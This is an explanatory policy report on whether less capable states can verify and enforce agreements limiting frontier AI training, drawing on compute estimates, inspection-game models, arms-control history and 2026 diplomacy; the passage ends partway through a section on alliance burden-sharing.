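# Whether less capable states can verify and enforce frontier AI agreements

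## The states, the proposed rules and the gap in capability

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China currently build these models, so those two countries are the frontier states. Every other country is a less capable state, a label that refers only to AI capability, regardless of wealth or military strength. Some of these countries, such as Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea, have enough economic, diplomatic or industrial weight to rank as middle powers.

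In September 2026 the leaders of about twenty less capable states asked for international checks on frontier AI. These checks would apply mainly to companies outside their borders. There seems to be no binding agreement limiting frontier AI anywhere, so there is no direct evidence of whether these governments could detect a violation, convince others of it, and penalize the violator. Accounts of how such an agreement would work are inferences from AI research and from older treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

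Monitoring, verification and enforcement are separate tasks, and a state can be good at the first but very bad at the last. Monitoring is collecting information about what a party is doing, for instance by photographing a new electrical substation from orbit. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party is keeping an agreement, for instance by working out whether the data centre the substation feeds holds more chips than its owner declared. Enforcement is stopping or punishing a violation once someone has found it.

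The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, uses a broader definition in *Verification of Frontier AI*. It defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, which covers claims about safety testing and model behaviour as well as the size of a computation. This definition includes cases where developers want outsiders to believe them, but a treaty also has to work when developers would rather avoid scrutiny.

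### Why training needs buildings full of chips

A training run is the computation that produces a model or improves it. Its size is a total of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a number. The number of chips a run needs follows from simple division:

$$N = \frac{C}{p \cdot u \cdot T}$$

Here *C* is the size of the run in FLOP, *p* is the peak speed of one chip, *u* is the fraction of that peak the job achieves, and *T* is the time available. Nvidia's H100, a specialised AI chip, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. If the job achieves 40% of that, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy one chip for about 7,900 years. Finishing in 100 days would take around 29,000 chips, which would draw some 20 megawatts, excluding cooling. These are round numbers for illustration and don't describe any particular model. The chips usually also have to exchange intermediate results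 throughout the run, so operators put them close together and wire them into what is in effect one machine.

Real machines are larger. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips, a hardware cost of about $7 billion and a power demand of about 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

Most proposals for checking frontier AI start from compute, the computing power used to train or run models, because it is physical, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that frontier developers can't do without compute, outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, engineers can measure it, and few companies have enough of it. The Board also says that the compute used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which is about a millionfold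 increase.

A limitation of the physical argument is that a developer can rent a data centre in another country, as the Board points out. No one can then tell from the location of the chips whose model they are training.

### How wide the gap is

Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States hosted about 75% of the total performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. That leaves roughly a tenth for all the less capable states together. These figures are uncertain, though no plausible correction would bring the less capable states to parity. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their machines, and the data are more than a year and a half old. The figures also show where the machines are, not who uses them.

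The gap can also be measured in time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but they suggest that less capable states are much less far behind in time than in compute. A frontier state would therefore want them in an agreement even though they have little compute to limit today.

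China's position is contested. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is not a neutral source, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence, and that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Chinese developers could be years behind in chips but only months behind in models if they can rent foreign machines or get more out of the ones they have. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which suggests that US officials take the renting problem seriously.

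### Four kinds of capacity

A state can be strong in one of four respects and weak in another. These are AI capability, which is the ability to build frontier models; military strength; institutional capacity, which consists of laboratories, inspectors and regulators that can competently assess a model or a data centre; and position in the chip supply chain. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

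These are only loosely related, as four less capable states show. The ratings are rough judgements, and several could reasonably be one level higher or lower.

| | AI capability | Military strength | Institutional capacity | Chip supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No frontier model | Mid-sized NATO member without nuclear weapons of its own | Solid: experienced export-control officials and EU-level AI regulation | Very strong: ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips |
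| United Kingdom | Strong research base, including the head office of American-owned Google DeepMind, but no British-owned frontier model | Nuclear-armed | High: its AI Security Institute tests frontier models | Moderate: the chip designer Arm, no leading-edge factories |
| Singapore | Regional-language models | Small, well-equipped forces | Considerable: a national AI safety institute | Moderate: factories for older chips, and a trading hub |
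| Kenya | No frontier model | Modest, regional | Thin, though Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes | Negligible |

Military strength predicts very little about a state's ability to verify or enforce an AI agreement. The Netherlands has a mid-sized army but makes a machine that the chip industry depends on, while the nuclear-armed United Kingdom has no equivalent. How much leverage such a machine gives its supplier is a question about enforcement. A state can also build institutional capacity without having a frontier model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute helps to develop evaluation tools and common practices, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, and the country's digital minister was pleased to note that OpenAI had singled out the institute in an article on safety standards. Praise from a developer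 is weak evidence that the institute could catch that developer cheating, but it does show that a small state can take part in discussions of safety standards.

Kenya is a hard case because it has a vote and a stake in how the technology turns out, but little else to offer. If verification depends on each state doing its own checking, Kenya will have to trust what others tell it.

### Three kinds of rule

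The capabilities a state needs depend on the agreement's terms. Proposals contain three main kinds of rule, and a treaty could combine them.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The most developed example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Under MIRI's draft agreement, written by Scher and colleagues, signatories would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities, and smaller runs would need neither.

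The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the draft would prohibit new training runs of either size. Existing models could stay in use. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and argue that the limit should therefore be conservative.

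The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a milder scheme, which would require notice instead of the limit MIRI proposes. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company supplying the compute would check for that notice before granting access. This works best when the developer and supplier are different companies, because a firm that trains in its own data centres would be checking its own compliance.

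**Declarations of chips and data centres.** Parties would declare which chips and data centres they own and where they are, and others would check the declarations. The MIRI draft would also require any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through purchase records, power consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues argue for including existing chips because the danger lies in the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even though counting only new ones would be easier and they will soon outnumber old ones.

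On the same assumptions as before, a permitted, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s delivers about 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. It would cross the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24, so the chip limit protects the prohibition fairly well. Lower-precision arithmetic would roughly halve both times.

**Tests triggered by capability.** The third kind of rule depends on what a model can do, such as help to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks unaided. The clearest official example is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Its signatories want testing before deployment and suggest an international institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". A stricter treaty could require a halt instead of a meeting.

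The choice between the first and third kinds of rule depends on which mistake is worse. A compute threshold applies before the model exists, but FLOP is only a rough proxy for danger. Historically, the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years and would fall below the MIRI draft's monitored band. The transformer architecture behind today's language models reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself. This is why the draft also restricts research into better algorithms, its most intrusive provision and probably the hardest to win support for. The justification is that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so interviews and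 whistleblowers might be enough to monitor them.

Capability tests measure the right thing, but they find a dangerous capability only after the model has been trained, when controls must also cover the model's use and theft. Scher and colleagues add that there is no reliable way to predict when a dangerous capability will appear. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak for one party to verify those workings for another. Testers therefore have to rely on observing the model's behavior.

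For a state without frontier AI, the three kinds of rule differ in how much verification depends on the cooperation of the party under suspicion. Rules on buildings and chips depend on it least, because an outsider can look for physical objects. Checking the size of a training run requires knowing what the chips were doing, and testing a model requires access to it.

The MIRI draft would make the United States and China the initial members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and it gives special consideration to their independent verification efforts. Other states could join the council if they have significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands might qualify under that wording, but Kenya would not. The draft has no official standing, and its authors say that the political will for it does not exist.

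### Where diplomacy stood at the end of November 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, as the United Nations General Assembly gathered in New York. The call asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to explore founding an international body, building on existing arrangements, that could write standards, make verification possible and bring governments together.

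Twenty-two people signed the statement at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The countries were Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Australia and Canada. The statement was open to further signatures, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

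The absentees matter as much as the signatories. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the states missing at the launch, and South Korea was also absent. Neither frontier state signed, nor did several of the middle powers with the most to contribute. The state with the strongest testing institute of the four in the table did not sign either.

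The Call also asks little of governments. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds. The Call is not binding and proposes no limit on training. It mentions verification once, as something a future institution might enable, and does not mention enforcement.

Even this much conflicts with American policy. On 1 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official had said Washington would press members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to establish new AI oversight bodies. The United States has preferred to talk privately with China.

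That conversation took shape at the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits ("super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI) and a bilateral channel for incidents. The next exchange was to take place by November. The Tribune's opinion article *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) identified the weak point as the lack of a published definition of an AI incident shared by Washington and Beijing. The Cold War hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

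Later statements explained some of the purpose but gave few details of how the arrangement would work. Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Accounts also differ on how firm the commitment to the channel is. The White House said that the two countries had agreed to establish it, while The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore one.

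Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Later in the same interview, he described a narrower agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

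The Chinese account is vaguer still. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi proposed to Trump that the two countries work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The foreign ministry's account also describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

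The safest reading is that both governments endorse human control as a principle, but only one claims a specific military commitment. Even that commitment would be a rule about how armed forces use AI, and counting chips or measuring training runs would not help verify it.

Companies have also made promises. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November and promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak. France stayed out of the September statement but now has its own initiative, addressed to firms.

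The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami, which will take place on 14 and 15 December 2026 according to HuffPost Greece's *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20*. Trump and Xi expect to meet there for the fourth time that year. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) describes AI as one of three pillars of an agenda that the American hosts have narrowed, with an emphasis on deregulation and innovation. The leaders of several G20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Australia, signed the September Call.

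## What makes monitoring and the threat of punishment credible

The September Call does not specify what should happen to anyone who breaks the rules. This gap matters because a treaty limiting frontier AI would have to restrain even a government that expected to gain from cheating. Whether it could do so depends on the size of the gain, the size of the penalty and the likelihood of being penalized.

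### A condition for deterrence

Suppose that a violator gains *G* if it escapes punishment and loses *L* if other states punish it, while keeping the agreement is worth zero. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects the violation, and *q* the chance that detection leads to punishment. The violator then suffers punishment with probability *pq*, and on average cheating is worth

$$(1-pq)\,G - pq\,L$$

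Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which happens when

$$pq \ge \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If *G* = 10 and *L* = 40 (the units are arbitrary, since only the ratio matters), the right-hand side is 10/50, so *pq* must be at least 0.2. If one detection in four leads to punishment (*q* = 0.25), the monitor must catch at least 80% of violations. If only one in ten does (*q* = 0.1), *p* would have to be 2, which is impossible. Even a monitor that caught every violation would then fail to deter, and better satellites would not help unless *q* or *L* also rose.

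If *G* rises to 160 while *L* stays at 40, *pq* must reach 0.8. A government might expect a gain that large if it believed that a lead in AI would give it a decisive and lasting advantage over its rivals. The belief need not be true, because *G* is what the violator expects to gain. With *q* at 0.25, even perfect detection would raise *pq* only to 0.25, less than a third of what is required. If punishment always followed detection, the monitor would still have to catch four violations in five. The penalty would have to grow to 640 to bring the requirement back down to 0.2.

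The condition is a simplified inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines such a game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party, which may have an interest in cheating, is meeting a legal obligation such as a treaty. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates serious work on these models to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of inspection. It derives the same threshold for a treaty, but without *q*, because it assumes that detection always brings the sanction. That is a fair assumption for another of its examples, ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the inspector who finds a passenger without a ticket also charges the fine, but a treaty inspector has no such power to penalize the United States or China.

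Avenhaus also allows for false alarms, which the simple condition ignores. If a monitor sometimes accuses the innocent, compliance has a negative expected payoff, so the detection rate must be higher to deter violations. With *G* = 10 and *L* = 40 as before, and punishment always following detection, the required detection rate rises from 0.2 to 0.24 if a compliant state faces a one-in-ten chance of a false accusation that reduces its payoff by 20. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, therefore treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. As in any such test, an inspector must trade off missing real violations against accusing innocent parties, but the data come from a party that may be trying to avoid detection.

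False alarms also harm the inspector, so an inspector who fully trusts a state would rather stop checking, and a state that expects the checks to stop would rather cheat. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to commit to checking every time and to announce credibly, in advance, what rate of false alarms it will accept. At the right rate, compliance becomes an equilibrium. Deterrence therefore depends on a credible commitment to inspect as well as on the fear of punishment. An inspectorate with a fixed mandate could probably make that commitment more easily than a small government that has to decide each year whether to risk angering Washington or Beijing.

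*L* is net of any gain the violator keeps. This matters for AI because punishment may not take that gain away. Once a developer has finished a training run and copied the model, sanctions will not undo the training. A penalty of 50 imposed on a violator that keeps its gain of 10 leaves a net loss of 40, as in the first example. If the violator keeps a gain of 160, the same penalty leaves it 110 ahead, and no detection rate will deter it. It is therefore better to catch a run early. Avenhaus includes this effect in a separate model, where the violator's profit grows with the time before detection.

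The arithmetic also assumes a single decision-maker who knows *p* and *q*, cares only about average outcomes and breaks the rules deliberately. But a leader who likes to gamble is harder to deter than the condition implies, and a company might break a limit without telling its government. There is also no record from which to estimate *q*, because no state has yet tried to punish a breach of a frontier AI treaty. The numbers are illustrations of how the quantities trade off against each other, not estimates.

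### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that the arms control debate of his day paid too much attention to *p* and too little to *q* and *L*. In his 1960 RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to be better off even if caught. He put the point as a question in the title of his 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" A government that plans to cheat can prepare to hide the violation and, if it is detected, to discourage, dodge or absorb the response.

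Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reviews the responses to violations that Iklé considered. Iklé had little faith in world opinion because people forget so quickly. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also expected them to be hard to sustain, since the injured state may not want to risk other policies over a violation it can no longer undo, and he doubted that they would be viable without military measures behind them.

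Iklé divided the military measures into restorative and punitive ones. Restorative measures return the injured side to the position it would have been in without the treaty. A cheater who faces nothing worse can't lose. In the terms used above, *L* is zero, so *pq* must equal 1, and deterrence requires perfect detection followed by certain punishment. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated, for instance through a lasting military build-up against it. They also cost the punisher more, and Iklé thought that states had to show in advance that they would accept the expense and the risk of a sharper arms race.

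Less capable states lack even the weak response to a violation of an AI agreement. If China broke a limit on training, the United States could at least restore its position by resuming its own large runs. Germany or Kenya has no such runs to resume, so it would have to find something that hurts the violator or persuade someone else to act.

Critics of arms control still make Iklé's complaint. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If this is even partly true of the most powerful enforcer there is, we should not assume a high *q* for a treaty whose enforcers are weaker than the violator.

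Roberts, writing in 2001, is less pessimistic. By then arms control had standing commissions, inspectorates and a role for the UN Security Council, none of which Iklé had foreseen in detail. Roberts also reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, credited sanctions with helping to change the leadership's decisions. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon five years after the article appeared, which weakens that example. The institutions have lasted better, though most of them help states establish and discuss a violation and leave punishment to governments.

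Research on verifying AI agreements has much the same emphasis that bothered Iklé. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to locate chips and check what they are doing. It assumes strong political will and does not cover enforcement. This is a sensible way to divide a large problem, but it means that a high feasibility rating for a monitoring method concerns only *p*.

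### Why a state might refuse good monitoring

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why money and skill often can't raise *p* at will. The access that would let inspectors confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also show them how to attack the base. The monitored state will then refuse access, even if it intends to comply.

Their formal model has one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. Monitoring has to be good enough that secret arming would not pay, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or to arm more effectively. They call this the security requirement. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies both. In the notation used here, with *p*<sub>max</sub> as the highest detection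 rate that the monitored state can safely allow,

$$\frac{G}{q\,(G+L)} \le p_{\max}$$

In Coe and Vaynman's model, detected cheating always ends the deal, so *q*, the chance of a response in the earlier condition, is effectively 1. When *q* is lower, deterring cheating takes more intrusive inspection, which the monitored state is no more willing to accept. For example, if *G* = 10, *L* = 40 and the monitored state will tolerate a detection rate of at most 0.6, *q* must be at least one third. A monitor whose findings lead to punishment less often than that needs deeper access than the monitored state will allow.

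When outside observation is good enough, the security requirement no longer applies. Coe and Vaynman call such an agreement a closed deal, and their best example is the limits on large warships that the great powers agreed to between the world wars. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that spies and journalists could watch, and the British Admiralty saw no need for inspections. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor from outside, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly change roles. Inspectors could have checked these, as they had in Germany after 1918, but Britain would not let them into its depots. Its stocks were so low that an inspection would have shown France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

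By 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union were able to make an open deal with inspections, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of their land-based missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself, and the final terms were narrower. At one production site, for example, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

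Iraq in the 1990s is the most disputed case. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because they might help the United States overthrow him, even though he was no longer hiding active weapons programmes. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. Coe and Vaynman also argue that sufficiently thorough and permanent inspections would have satisfied the United States and averted the 2003 war. Nobody can check this counterfactual, and they acknowledge that other scholars think inspections could never have proved that the weapons programmes were gone.

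The theory fits these cases well, though Coe and Vaynman chose them. They point out that the arms races in the three settings they examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the settings were important. But we can't tell from this figure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, since rival ambitions were at work in all three.

### Whether a weak monitor is easier to accept

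By Coe and Vaynman's logic, the danger of admitting an inspector depends on what the inspector's government can do with the information. A tour of a Chinese data centre might reveal the weak points in its power supply, which would interest a saboteur, and how its chips work together, which would interest a competitor. Kenya could do very little with either. Beijing should therefore find a Kenyan inspector more acceptable than an American one, and could allow the Kenyan deeper access for the same risk.

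The advantage disappears if what the inspector learns reaches a rival. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. In practice, they note, this might fail because the third party may be biased or an adversary may penetrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. To Beijing, a Canadian inspector might be little better than an American one, because Canada and the United States share intelligence closely. A state with no allies but poor computer security may leak just as much.

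A monitor is acceptable if it has little ability to exploit secrets and a proven ability to keep them. Many states that are too weak to exploit what they see also can't protect it, while the states with the best counter-intelligence tend to have capable armed forces, AI companies of their own or close ties to Washington. A state that is behind in AI can still be dangerous. Britain, for example, has the means to attack a data centre. Singapore may come closer than most to meeting both requirements, though that is a guess about how Beijing and Washington would see it.

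Part of the solution may be equipment that shows any inspector only the agreed information, like the missile sensor of 1987. The inspector's nationality would then matter less, as long as the inspected state trusted the equipment.

### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rate 24 military technologies on two scales to find where this problem is worst. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much an inspector would see besides the thing under inspection.

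| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range ballistic missiles from the 1970s | Exposure is the main obstacle: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Detection is the main obstacle: nuclear technology | Both obstacles at once: drones, cyber weapons, modern space weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone", and report that almost no technology there has come under an arms control agreement. Nuclear technology shows that civilian use alone doesn't rule out an agreement. A reactor programme can hide a weapons programme, but nuclear work is separate from most of the economy, so states can let inspectors in without revealing much else.

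AI seems to fall in the dead zone, since the same chips in the same building can serve a chatbot, a drug company and an air force. Vaynman and Volpe's data support this only indirectly, because they exclude components such as microprocessors on the grounds that a component is not a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe say most of the technologies they left out would count as both hard to distinguish and widely used. But they warn against treating the lack of agreements on those technologies as evidence for their theory, because states had little to gain from limiting them.

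The difficulty of inspection depends on the rule as well as the technology. A compute threshold applies to both military and civilian training, so inspectors don't have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles so that inspectors didn't have to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory. The powers would then have had to give up tractors too. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would likewise ban large civilian training runs along with military ones. This would make inspection easier, but inspectors would still have to tell a large training run from ordinary commercial use of a finished model.

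A technology can also move from one corner to another. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes to the missiles, which by the 1970s stood in buried silos at isolated sites and looked nothing like space launchers. Both things happened, and it's hard to say which mattered more. If the changes to the missiles did, governments could try to make different uses of AI hardware easier to tell apart. One option Scher and Thiergart discuss is limiting the connections between groups of chips so that they can serve a finished model but can't efficiently join a large training run.

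### Whether better analysis makes exposure worse

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that better monitoring technology could make even limited access more revealing, although it should also provide more assurance from less access. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a treaty under which the United States and China declare every training run above a threshold. Software good enough to spot an undeclared run could also be used to draw conclusions from routine compliance reports. A series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records might show how reliable a country's computing base is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and data on power consumption, these records might reveal when the next model is due.

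Daley expects a feedback loop in which the inspected state worries about what rivals could infer and so hands over less. This leaves more uncertainty about compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty use to demand more access, and that revives the worry about espionage. The standard of proof can keep changing because it is partly a political choice. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspections.

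Better analysis can make exposure worse, but whether it does depends on how far it reduces the number of logs needed and how much more it reveals from each one. Suppose that a monitor needs six kinds of log from a data centre to reach the required detection rate, and that each reveals one unit of secrets, for a total of six. Better software reduces the need to two kinds. If it also doubles what each log reveals, the total falls to four and the treaty becomes safer. If it quadruples what each log reveals, the total rises to eight and exposure gets worse, as Daley argues. These numbers are invented, and there seem to be no measurements that would settle the question for real data centres.

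History gives Daley's argument limited support. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made missile limits easier to agree, but satellites worked without the other side's permission, so we can't infer much from them about records that a state has to hand over. The missile sensor is a better counterexample, because it gave inspectors what they needed while protecting other secrets. Daley's argument is harder to answer for stored records. A government can judge what a rival could learn from a log today, but the rival may keep the log and analyse it in five years with much better software. Storage is a particular problem when less capable states are the monitors, because their archive of American and Chinese compute records would be a tempting target for both countries' spies.

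Ben Harack, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, is more hopeful. In *AI Verification* (2026), he describes computing methods that let one party run agreed code on another's private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated these methods on a small scale. Unlike a human inspector, the code retains only what it was written to record. Harack concedes that current versions might not survive a determined attack by the United States or China, and thinks a robust system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

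Daley and Harack disagree less than it first appears, since both want a system that separates the answer about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected state check what information left the building. But Daley doubts that designers can guarantee this across a whole treaty, because a rival can study the timing and frequency of even yes-or-no answers. In practice, this means collecting little data and deleting it early, which makes it harder for the monitor to look back for patterns.

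Daley also notes that a state has no reason to warn rivals of its progress if it expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, and no monitoring technology can change that. This is the case of *G* = 160, and the problem is worse than the deterrence condition implies, because such a state may never join an agreement.

### Who has to believe the finding

A monitor that detects a violation must still get others to accept that it happened, and *q* depends heavily on whether it can. It has to convince the accused government, its own partners and the states that have not taken sides, and these groups want different kinds of evidence.

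A state accused of cheating usually knows whether it did, unless a company has hidden the violation from its own government. The state needs to believe, preferably before it decides whether to cheat, that the monitor could prove the case to others. It also needs to believe that compliance would clear it, because a state that expects punishment whatever it does gains nothing by complying. American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons, so Iraq got little credit for having stopped its weapons programmes.

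**The monitor's partners** would share the burden of punishing a violator, so they have a motive to find fault with the evidence. According to Roberts, the Reagan administration failed to persuade allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration had similar trouble convincing them about Iran's weapons programmes and the Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that it bombed. Many allies concluded that the Americans were unreliable with evidence. Roberts adds that arguing about the evidence can be more convenient than acting on it. If partners accept half of the monitor's findings and act on half of those, *q* is 0.25, and the monitor in the original example has to catch four violations in five.

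**Undecided states** may not feel threatened by a violation. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and that East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. An AI treaty could still need undecided states, because a violator under pressure at home might rent chips in one of them. Iklé thought evidence had to strike the public as "authoritative and impartial", and for these states that probably means evidence they can examine themselves.

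Coe and Vaynman cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson showing that a state that publishes proof of cheating may lose its ability to detect the next case, because the violator learns how it was found out. Partners can examine secret evidence privately, but undecided states mostly can't. A less capable state that relies on American intelligence would also need American permission to publish, and its audience would have reason to wonder whose accusation it was. Kenya or Singapore might be more believable than the United States when accusing China, since neither has a frontier company to protect, but only if it had collected the evidence itself.

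## How unequal capability affects military coalitions and treaty participation

Collecting evidence independently costs money, and a state that expects others to pay may leave the work to them. Military alliances have long had this problem, and NATO's records show fairly well what each member contributed. Treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons provide evidence about which governments keep doing the paperwork and laboratory work after signing.

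### Who pays for a shared benefit

Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), the standard account of burden-sharing, treats security as a public good. Once an alliance provides security, it can't easily exclude one of its members, and protecting one more country may cost almost nothing. If NATO was already defending Germany and France against a Soviet attack, for instance, it would spend very little extra to defend Belgium.

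Each member buys military strength until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that member. It ignores what the unit is worth to its allies. Let *v*<sub>i</sub> be the value of one more unit to member *i*, and *c* the cost of that unit. A member looking after itself stops buying when *v*<sub>i</sub> = *c*, but the alliance as a whole would do best to continue until

$$v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n = c$$

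The members therefore buy too little between them, and the one that values security most pays more than its share.

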